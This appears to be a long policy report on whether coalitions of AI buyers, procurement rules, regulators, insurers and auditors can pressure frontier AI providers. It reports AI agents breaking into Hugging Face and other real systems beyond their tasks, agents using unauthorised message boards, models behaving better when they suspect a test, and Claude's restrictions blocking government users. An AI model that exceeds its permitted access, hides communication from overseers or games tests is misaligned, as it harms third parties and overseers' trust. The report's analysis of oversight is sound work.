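In April 2026 San José's city council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. The Packard Foundation is providing $150,000 for the change. San José Spotlight reports that other foundations were reluctant to give money while the coalition was part of a government. With philanthropic funding, the coalition could avoid depending on dues, unlike the chemical manufacturers' association.

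Under the new arrangement, board members will serve as individuals, according to Macasero of The Mercury News. This may make it easier to recruit a board, but its members cannot commit their agencies to refuse a vendor. An agency's elected leaders or purchasing staff would still have to make that decision.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed that American states require a FactSheet before they award or renew any AI contract. A vendor could then not refuse without losing the contract, but it could still satisfy the rule with vague answers unless somebody checked them.

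### Banks and their supervisors

Unlike most cities, banks have government supervisors who examine how they manage risk, and this gives banks an additional reason to question AI suppliers. McKenzie (2026) points out in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* that banks are becoming accountable for systems they did not design and cannot see into. A bank that expects trouble with its supervisor is more likely to act on a supplier's bad answer, which raises p in the compliance condition. The supervisor disciplines the bank, which then has to use its contract to put pressure on the supplier.

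Supervisors have been slow to say what they expect. The Federal Reserve issued new guidance on the risks of models in April 2026, but it is not binding (Data Science & Engineering Experts, *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide*, 2026). It also doesn't cover generative AI or agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) says regulators had signalled that the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks must manage the risks anyway. In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

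In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) thinks examiners can do a good deal with their existing tools. By late autumn, examiners of national banks could ask about generative AI and agents too. Their concerns include what a system may do, how closely people oversee it, and how the bank tests it and manages the vendor. Controls should depend on how much damage a failure could do. A simple agent that can make payments may therefore need closer supervision than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

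These expectations address human control of AI more directly than most buyers' questionnaires do, but they cover only the bank's own use of a system. An examiner checks whether an agent could make an unauthorised payment at the bank, but is not responsible for checking whether the same model could help a stranger attack a power grid.

In *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026), executives at community banks said they depend on outside vendors to keep up with AI and need regulatory standards to deal with the added risk. Apparently they don't expect to get what they need by bargaining with vendors.

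The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, through which American financial firms and their trade associations work with the government on security, has proposed a standard label describing data and its sources. Crosman (2026), in *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?*, reports that the idea is "starting to take off". Such a label could help a bank find out where a model's training data came from, but not what the model can do.

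FINOS, an open-source software foundation for the financial industry, is developing common controls for AI services. Its participants include large banks, such as Citi and Morgan Stanley, and cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The project aims to replace the banks' separate lists of demands with a shared list that a supplier can meet once for all of them. The cloud companies also develop or sell advanced models, so some of the most important suppliers are helping to write the controls. These suppliers know what is technically possible, but they benefit if the requirements are easy to meet.

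### JPMorgan's letter to its suppliers

A large enough buyer may not need a coalition. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer, published an open letter to the bank's suppliers. He argued that software companies were putting new features ahead of security, and that so many firms relied on the same few services that one weakness could spread through the economy. He warned that software delivered over the internet is "quietly enabling cyber attackers" (quoted in Alger, 2025, *JPMorgan Chase & Co. CISO writes open letter to third-party suppliers*).

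*Infrastructure for Trust* (Buckley, 2025) says that JPMorgan now requires suppliers to document their training data, model development, fairness tests and monitoring. That would be an important demand on AI companies, but the letter was mainly about the security of software services, so it is safer to read the letter as a demand for better security.

JPMorgan Chase can back its requests with contracts. Its *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements*, revised in December 2025, sets minimum controls for suppliers. A single bank can also act without its competitors' agreement, which avoids most of the legal risk that ended the advertisers' alliance. There appears to be no public record of which suppliers changed their practices because of the letter, or of any frontier model provider losing the bank's business over it.

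### Universities, hospitals and large companies

American universities share a questionnaire called the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, or HECVAT. University security staff developed it with Educause, an association for technology in higher education, and other partners. It began with questions about information security, and the 2025 version added questions about AI. A supplier completes it once and can give the same answers to many universities, which review them separately. This saves work for suppliers and universities, but a false answer could mislead every university that relied on it.

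The Coalition for Health AI began in 2021 and brings together hospital systems, universities and technology companies. Mayo Clinic, Stanford, Microsoft and Google have taken part from early on. The coalition has published a standard "model card" on which developers themselves report a health AI product's intended use, training data, performance, known risks and limits.

The coalition also planned a network of independent laboratories to test health AI, which would have gone further towards third-party verification than anything the other groups have attempted. In 2024 several Republican members of Congress objected that large technology companies belonged to the coalition, which would help set up the laboratories. Their objection resembles the complaint about suppliers hiring their own auditors, though a company has much less control as a member of a large coalition than it has when it chooses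 its auditor.

The Data & Trust Alliance consists mainly of large companies from many industries. Walmart and Mastercard have been members, as have IBM and Meta, which also develop AI models. In 2021 it published questions about bias for employers to ask vendors of hiring software. It later developed standards for recording where data came from and how others may use it. Members can use either the questions or the standards in their purchasing, but the alliance does not appear to penalise vendors that refuse to comply.

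### Subjects the questions leave out

Most of what these groups ask concerns data protection, bias, security and documentation. The FactSheet has no question about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or whether it might deceive its users, evade monitoring or act outside its instructions. The nearest question is whether a person can overwrite the system's outputs. This ability helps when software wrongly refuses someone a housing benefit, but it protects much less against an agent that does harm before anyone has seen an output.

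Public buyers elsewhere have similar priorities. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), which works to improve public procurement, published a checklist advising agencies to ask about data ownership, check for bias, insist on human oversight and pay for a trial before buying. The European Commission (2023) published model contract clauses for public bodies, with one version for high-risk AI systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses cover matters in the European Union's AI Act and leave payment, liability and intellectual property to the rest of the contract. The American federal government, a much larger single buyer, has also drafted AI terms, including detailed rules on how suppliers handle its data.

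These priorities make sense for the buyers. A city that uses a biased system may harm its own residents and be sued, and a bank that leaks customers' data will have to answer to its regulators. Questions about bias also protect people outside the transaction, but only from harm the buyer might cause. Buyers have less reason to ask about other external harm, such as a criminal's use of the same model, and many lack the expertise to judge the answer.

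The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands for transparency or accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A small agency may reasonably prefer a modest clause that its vendor will sign over a strict one that leaves it without a product.

### Influence on frontier model providers

There appears to be no documented case of one of these groups changing how a frontier model provider trains, tests or releases its models. Private negotiations may have led to changes that neither side has announced. But a coalition would have good reason to publicise such a change, so the absence of examples is some evidence that these groups have had little effect.

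Part of the reason is that many of their members buy from companies that build products on another company's model. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine vendor representatives, all from firms with at most 200 people. Vendors that had built on models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 said they could not describe the training data because they had no access to that information. Some suggested that the form include standard answers for the common models, since "everyone is using GPT".

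The GovAI Coalition's questions therefore reach the small company that sells a permit-processing tool, but not necessarily the frontier model provider whose model the tool uses. Clothing brands had a similar problem with subcontractors hidden behind their direct suppliers. Standard answers would save the small vendors some work, but only the frontier model provider could supply new facts about its model. A coalition that wanted those facts would have to ask the provider directly or require its vendors to demand them, and a vendor with ten employees has little leverage over OpenAI.

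Frontier model providers respond to customers on some subjects. In March 2023, after criticism from developers, OpenAI stopped training its models on data that customers sent through its API unless they agreed. No buyers' coalition was responsible, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to reassure businesses. The change also protected customers' own data, and buyers are most willing to insist on requirements of that kind.

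The table compares the groups, with JPMorgan as an example of a buyer acting alone.

| Body | Who belongs | Are AI suppliers inside? | Main subjects | Who checks the answers | If a supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Coalition | Over 900 public agencies | Yes, without a vote | Data, performance, bias, human oversight | Coalition checks completeness; agencies judge the rest | Each agency decides |
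| Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council | Financial firms and trade associations | Not known to have a role in the label | Data and its sources | No central check known | No joint penalty known |
| FINOS | Banks and technology companies | Yes, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon | Common controls for AI services | Mainly each bank | Each bank decides |
| HECVAT | Universities and their associations | Suppliers answer; universities lead | Security, privacy, AI | Each university | Each university decides |
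| Coalition for Health AI | Hospitals, universities, technology companies | Yes, including Microsoft and Google | Intended use, data, performance, risks | Mainly each hospital; independent laboratories planned | Each hospital decides |
| Data & Trust Alliance | Large companies | Yes, IBM and Meta have been members | Bias in hiring, origin of data | Each company | Each company decides |
| JPMorgan Chase | One bank | No | Software security | The bank | May lose the bank's business |

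## How much pressure AI buyers can put on frontier model providers

No existing group of AI buyers appears to have changed how a frontier model provider works, though none is known to have threatened to take its members' business elsewhere. Much of the information needed to judge such a threat became public in October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances before selling shares on the stock market.

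### Revenue and customers

Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% came from businesses that pay by usage. OpenAI depends less on businesses, which supplied just over half of its revenue in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). Losing business sales would therefore hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI.

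| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Share from businesses | About 80% (first half of 2026) | Just over 50% (third quarter) |
| Cash | About $131 billion in October | Over $130 billion at the end of September |
| Commitments to pay for computing and infrastructure | $900.9 billion | About $750 billion by the end of the decade |

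The figures for Anthropic's quarterly revenue and cash come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and those for its commitments from *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's revenue figure comes from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and the figures for its cash and commitments from a Korean report, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026).

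A few customers matter far more to Anthropic than the rest. In 2025 its two largest each supplied 12% of its revenue, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). In 2026 the five largest together supplied about 25%, and none supplied more than 10%. At the pace of the first half, that 25% is about $8 billion a year. By April, Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers spending over $1 million a year, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A coalition of customers spending $1 million each would need about 8,000 members to match the spending of the top five.

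Anthropic has not named its largest customers. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese report, mentions investors' speculation that the top two in 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which sell tools for writing software. Companies like these would be poorly suited to a coalition, because their own customers expect the best available models and would probably switch to a competitor if one was no longer offered.

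Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the business market for AI models. If all three refused a coalition's requirement, its members would have few other suppliers to choose from. But if one accepted, it could win the members' orders from the other two, so each would have some reason to accept before its rivals did.

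### Whether buyers could move their work

Contracts would not stop many of Anthropic's customers from putting pressure on the company, because they can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted work left to deliver, roughly four months' revenue at the pace of the first half. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering discounts to customers that commit to a minimum spend over several years. To keep its members free to leave, a coalition would have to ask them to give up those discounts or to insist on a right to cancel if the provider breached the safety requirement.

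The technical work is harder to move, especially if the model carries out long tasks as an agent and the business has built other software around it. In a 2025 survey of large companies by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% were using five or more models. Yet Menlo Ventures reported the same year that only 11% of the businesses it surveyed had switched providers in the previous twelve months, while most had moved to a newer model from their existing provider. Both surveys are old by the standards of this market, but they suggest that a company with accounts at several providers isn't necessarily ready to move work between them, since it may use one model for programming and another for customer service.

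Buyers can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that these trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. A model a few months behind may be good enough for summarising insurance claims, but the gap will matter to a business that wants the most capable agent. Many of the best open-weight models are also Chinese, which rules them out for some banks and public agencies.

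Buyers who switch to an open-weight model could also defeat the purpose of the requirement. Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it, and users can remove many of its safeguards. A coalition that drove its members from a partly compliant provider to an untested open-weight model might punish the provider without making outsiders any safer. The coalition would need to apply the same tests to open-weight models as to the provider's models.

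### Putting AI numbers into the compliance condition

Suppose the members of an AI buyers' coalition spend $6 billion a year with one provider and can move half of it elsewhere, and that meeting the coalition's safety requirement would cost the provider $1 billion a year. The provider then has a financial reason to comply only if it expects to lose more than $1 billion a year by refusing. The $6 billion is a demanding assumption, because it would be about 9% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, or 15% of OpenAI's.

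The table varies the chance that a check detects a breach (d), the chance that members act on it (p), and the share of the freed computing capacity the provider resells (r).

| Case | d | p | r | Expected loss at a 50% margin | Expected loss at an 85% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | $0.225 billion | $0.383 billion |
| Strong enforcement | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | $1.215 billion | $2.066 billion |
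| Strong enforcement, most capacity resold | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | $0.243 billion | $0.413 billion |

If enforcement is weak, the provider does better to refuse at either margin. Strong enforcement makes compliance worthwhile even if the coalition gains no members. At a 50% margin and with nothing resold, d and p would both have to reach about 82% before the expected loss equalled the $1 billion cost of complying. Few of the coalitions in earlier cases achieved both. The Alliance in Bangladesh was willing to suspend factories, but its records of their safety checks were often wrong.

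Anthropic's accounts suggest that a 50% margin is too low an estimate. The company spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers in the first half of 2026, which left about 85% of its revenue. Other costs, such as payments to cloud companies for selling its models, may lower that share. But Anthropic owes much of its computing bill however much its customers use, so losing a customer may save it very little in the short term.

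The resale term has a larger effect. Even with strong enforcement, the provider would refuse if it could resell more than about 18% of the freed capacity at a 50% margin, or more than about 52% at an 85% margin. The evidence on whether it could resell that much is mixed. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has already committed to buy. Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of the year, four times what it spent on serving customers. If customers left, it could use the freed capacity to train its next model, though this would bring in no money immediately.

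OpenAI's position in late 2026 was different. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue, a projection of yearly sales from recent ones, was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than the company had hoped for. A provider selling less than it planned will struggle to replace customers who leave. The same coalition could therefore have little influence over a provider one year and a good deal the next, depending on how well the provider's latest model had sold.

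The formula also leaves out the stock market. Anthropic sold its shares in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. If investors kept to that ratio, losing $3 billion in yearly orders would reduce the company's value by about $67 billion. They would probably react much less to a dispute they expected to end soon. But even a small fraction of that $67 billion would exceed the $1 billion cost of complying, so a public departure by well-known customers might put more pressure on Anthropic than the lost orders alone.

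A lack of money would not force either provider to give in to buyers. Both had about $130 billion in cash, and Anthropic then raised another $81.3 billion from its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The $1 billion cost is invented, and the actual cost would depend heavily on the requirement. Letting an outside laboratory test a model before release should cost far less, while holding a model back for months or making it less useful could cost far more. People at OpenAI blamed its flat revenue largely on the disappointing debut of its GPT-6.2 model. A 20% shortfall from the company's target is about $12.5 billion a year, more than twice the imagined coalition's total spending. Buyers might obtain tests, reports and access for inspectors, but they could not offer enough money to outweigh the rewards of having the best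 model.

### What buyers want

Buyers lose money from leaks, errors and outages, but usually not from harm to third parties. Some protections against that harm may even make the product worse for buyers. For example, a safeguard against biological weapons might block a hospital laboratory's ordinary questions about viruses.

The evidence on customers' behaviour mostly fits this. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models were less useful than its rivals', and to problems with data retention on its Fable model. Self-interest would explain why customers reacted to both. Fortune (2026) does attribute part of Anthropic's popularity with businesses to its focus on AI safety, but a bank may consider a model safe simply because it protects the bank's data and behaves predictably.

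Buyers' interests overlap most with the public's on the safety of AI agents. An agent that ignores its instructions may break into a stranger's computer, but it may also delete its owner's files or make payments that nobody approved. Coalition members would therefore have a selfish reason to enforce a requirement that providers test for this behaviour. They would have much less reason to enforce a requirement about weapons, even if the possible harm were greater.

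### Customers' reactions to the 2026 incidents

During an OpenAI test in July 2026, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's sales to businesses still more than doubled between July and late September, according to people familiar with its finances quoted by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. This suggests that businesses do not punish providers for harming third parties.

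OpenAI's growth then stopped, but the reports do not attribute this to the incidents. 박 says both individuals and businesses had increased their spending less than OpenAI expected, and cites the weak debut of GPT-6.2 as the reason. There appears to be no public case of a large customer leaving OpenAI or renegotiating its contract because of what the agents did.

This evidence is fairly weak. Total sales can rise while cautious customers leave, and OpenAI was selling popular new programming tools at the time. Companies seldom publish their contracts, so some may have got better terms privately. OpenAI's insiders may also have preferred to blame a product rather than the company's reputation. A better test would compare OpenAI's existing customers with similar customers of other providers before and after July. But any departures were evidently too few to prevent a very good quarter. Customers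 who had lost nothing in the break-in had little reason to bear the cost of switching.

### Cloud companies and favoured customers

The buyers with the most power over Anthropic are cloud companies. About 48% of its revenue in 2026 came through them, mainly Amazon and Google, which sell Claude to their own business customers. Like the traders who bought most of the soy grown in the Amazon rainforest, they stand between the producer and a great many final buyers. If Amazon and Google refused to sell a model until an outside laboratory had tested it, they could threaten far more than $6 billion in sales.

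Cloud companies also have strong reasons to keep selling Claude. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic. Amazon's accounts recorded a rise of about $50.5 billion in the value of its Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic has also promised to pay Amazon, Google's parent company, Microsoft and SpaceXAI at least $389.9 billion for computing. A cloud company that stopped selling Claude would lose its share of the sales, reduce the value of its investment and weaken one of its largest customers.

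These investors cannot easily use their shares to demand safety either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company's "strategic business partners" mainly hold non-voting shares and that the co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders.

Google also competes with Anthropic, so if it led a coalition that rejected Claude, the refusal might be about safety or might be an attempt to win customers for Google's own models. Competition authorities would ask which it was, since X's case against its advertisers failed partly because X had not alleged that a rival platform was behind the boycott. A coalition could take technical advice from cloud companies but give votes only to customers that neither invest in providers nor sell models.

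Ordinary customers can have conflicting interests too. Providers sometimes give selected companies early access to a new model, which can help a bank find weaknesses in its software before attackers do. A bank that hopes for early access might hesitate to publicly accuse the provider of a breach. The effect on p is hard to estimate because a customer that stays silent leaves no record of its reasons.

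### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A powerful buyer can also demand fewer restrictions. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a risk to the department's supply chain, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also cover military contractors' work for the department, so Anthropic stood to lose business beyond its own contract.

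Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain risk designations in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. In September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other, two to one.

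In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit described the department's concern as one of reliability. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The majority held that the department could reasonably worry about whether the model would work when needed. It rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about regulating AI.

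On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The request still appeared to be pending in late November.

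The department used its power as a customer to demand that a supplier, Anthropic, drop its limits on dangerous uses. People disagree about whether this was an attack on safety. The department's defenders can say that an elected government should decide, within the law, how its forces use a tool, and that soldiers cannot depend on software whose maker may object halfway through an operation. Anthropic's supporters can reply that the law does not yet deal adequately with machines that choose their own targets, so "any lawful use" permits many uses that might harm people.

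The threat did not work on Anthropic. The $200 million contract equalled only about 1.2% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and the company earned more in the third quarter than in the previous six months. It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law weigh its public purpose alongside profit. Like X under Elon Musk, Anthropic did not behave as the compliance condition predicts for a supplier that cares only about money, though Anthropic resisted in order to keep its restrictions.

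The effect on other providers may be larger. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, observes that every other frontier developer saw the consequences of defying the government. A private coalition that required limits on military uses could force a provider to choose between the coalition's members and the Pentagon. Any members that were military contractors would face a similar choice.

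### Federal purchasing as a lever

The federal government has some advantages over a private coalition. It is a single customer, so it can refuse to buy without an agreement between competing buyers, and its refusal is not a group boycott. It can also write its requirements into law.

Tillipman shows how government purchasing could turn a voluntary scheme into an obligation. An executive order in mid-2026 invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but agencies could score bidders higher if they take part, and later reject those that don't. The government's security programme for cloud services developed in a similar way. It began as guidance, became a practical condition of selling to agencies, and eventually became law.

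Federal requirements can also reach suppliers that never sign a federal contract. The Energy Department's clause on "unbiased" AI applies to subcontractors at every level. Contractors that falsely certify compliance can face claims under the False Claims Act, so they have good reason to demand evidence from the company whose model they use. A large military contractor with a legal duty to obtain answers would have more leverage over OpenAI than the small vendors that fill in the GovAI Coalition's forms.

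Some federal standards have spread to private customers. Section 508, a federal law, requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Tillipman writes that other buyers began asking for the same accessibility documents, and that vendors found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain two. The same pressure could discourage an AI provider from testing only the version it sells to coalition members. That effect is less certain with AI because a provider can run the same model with different safeguards for different customers.

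The main weakness of using government purchasing to raise safety standards is that the government decides what to ask for. It can use the same purchasing system to require tests for dangerous abilities, political neutrality or the removal of limits on military use, and a new administration can change the requirements. Suppliers can also resist, as contractors did when they narrowed the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules and delayed them for years.

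Under the 2026 order, a classified test determines which models count as most capable, so other buyers cannot see what it measures. Tillipman warns that taking part gives both the developer and the agency a credential, although the resulting label marks a model as risky and does not certify it as safe. A provider could use that credential to deflect safety concerns. A private coalition could make better use of federal testing if the government published the methods and results without the details that would help attackers.

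### Insurers

Insurers could give buyers a financial reason to care about some harm to outsiders. A business normally expects its liability policy to pay if it injures someone. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI became available in the standard policy wording that Verisk, an insurance data company, drafts for American insurers. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion, covering almost any use of AI, for several kinds of liability policy. Insurers are cautious partly because thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

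A business whose insurance excludes AI must pay for any damage its AI system causes, which should make it more willing to leave an unsafe provider. But an exclusion that applies to all AI gives careful buyers no advantage. The business may instead use less AI, or keep using the same system and hope nothing goes wrong. Buyers would have a stronger reason to choose tested models if insurers charged them less for doing so.

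Some insurers sell cover for AI failures. The German insurer Munich Re has done so since 2018 and examines a system before insuring it. Its experts, like Nestlé's auditors at the peanut plant, work for a company that loses money if they miss a fault. A coalition could negotiate such policies for its members and make the provider's cooperation a condition of cover.

Insurance would still leave a large gap. A policy covers harm the policyholder is legally responsible for, such as an unauthorised payment by a bank's own AI agent, so the bank's premium would not reflect the risk that strangers misuse the same model. The provider's liability insurance might reflect that risk, but a company with $130 billion in cash can go without it.

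## What a frontier AI company could be asked to prove, and who could check it

Some requirements on AI companies are much easier to check than others. A buyer can find out in a minute whether a provider has published a safety report, but an investigator could need weeks inside the company to find out whether it ran the tests the report describes. The table lists the requirements from easiest to hardest to check.

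| Requirement | Example | What a checker needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | A safety policy, or a report on each new model | An internet connection | The document may be vague or untrue |
| Test results on a released model | How often the model cheats on its tasks | A customer's account | The model may behave better when it suspects a test |
| Security controls | Limits on who can copy the trained model | Visits, records and interviews with staff | Controls may lapse after the visit |
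| Incident reports | Notice that an agent has broken into another company | The provider's logs, or a victim who complains | The provider may not notice the incident, or may not report it |
| Conduct before release | How the company tests models and uses them internally | Long access to confidential records | The company chooses what the checker sees |
| Promises about future models | A promise to pause if a model is too dangerous | Nothing helps until the time comes | The company can withdraw the promise |

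Tests of released models suit buyers well because an outside laboratory can buy access like any other customer and repeat the tests. But terms of use often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and a provider can close the account of anyone who tries. Buyers could ask the provider for written permission for such testing.

Incident reports are harder to check because outsiders seldom know what a company has left out. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could see the attack on its own systems. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, which OpenAI described in a conference talk. Without that talk, customers would have had little chance of learning about the message boards.

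A company's conduct before release may matter most for harm to outsiders. About 95% of the agents in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. No customer could have tested that model, and a requirement limited to products on the market would not have applied to it.

### How AI companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored them on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting trained models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that kept good security measures secret would also have scored zero, so the study may understate how well companies behaved.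 Customers relying on public information would also have been unable to tell such a company from one with poor security.

Google broke its commitment to publish reports on its models when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, a short document on a model's abilities and risks, as *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out. Critics noticed the missing card almost at once, and Google published one some weeks later. A skipped test would have been much harder for them to notice. The same paper observes that an internal council at Google DeepMind reviews whether the company follows its own safety framework.

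Anthropic made a more ambitious promise in 2023, to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. In February 2026 it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers. The argument may be correct, and openly withdrawing a promise is more honest than ignoring it. But the promise was part of Anthropic's own policy, so the company could change it without anyone's consent, and a bank that had chosen Claude because of the promise had no remedy.

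A promise to pause is easy to make while dangerous models are years away, but by the time it applies, keeping it could lose the company billions of dollars and its lead over competitors. Buyers would do better to ask for things a provider can do now, such as giving an outside laboratory access to each model before release. They could also ask for notice before the provider weakens its safety policy, and for the right to cancel their contracts if it does.

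### Duties under state law

Three American states have turned some voluntary commitments into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also protects whistleblowers and generally gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They will have to report incidents within 72 hours and could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

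A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

These laws leave gaps. California's SB 53 still lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and might not cover a break-in that hurt nobody. The fines are also small for a company like Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

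Buyers could fill some of the gaps by contract. They could require a provider to send them a copy of each incident report it files with a state, meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline wherever the incident happens, and report any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. They could also ask for independent audits before 2028 and for the auditor's full findings. Sending customers a report already prepared for a state would add little to a provider's costs. A customer could also act on a breach of contract itself, whereas SB 53 leaves enforcement to California's attorney general.

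### Who checks AI companies now

Several organisations already test frontier models or study how to audit the companies that make them, but they mostly depend on those companies for access to anything confidential.

METR, an American nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do and how they misbehave. It accepts free use of AI companies' models but no payment from them for its assessments. After the Hugging Face break-in, it called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. Ideally, outsiders would carry out these investigations or at least review them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

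The UK government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. The institute has since studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tests some models before release. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need AI companies' fees. But testing can endanger outsiders. In August 2026 the institute reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work. A coalition would need to ask any laboratory it hired how it keeps its tests secure.

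The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, when it went by another name. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had found two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Outside testing changed the product in this case, although OpenAI had good reason to want those weaknesses fixed.

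Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in testing whether AI models deceive people or secretly break rules. It has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, works on how audits should operate but does not audit companies itself. Its *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that a customer can tell a quick review from a thorough one. They range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Most outside checks today probably reach the lowest level at best. AVERI wants auditors to see confidential information and to examine the whole company as well as its models.

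In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported accurately under a system in which polluters neither chose nor paid them. AI evaluators have partly solved the payment problem, but AI companies still decide whether to invite an evaluator.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the July break-in gives a good idea of what outsiders can establish when a company cooperates. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine.

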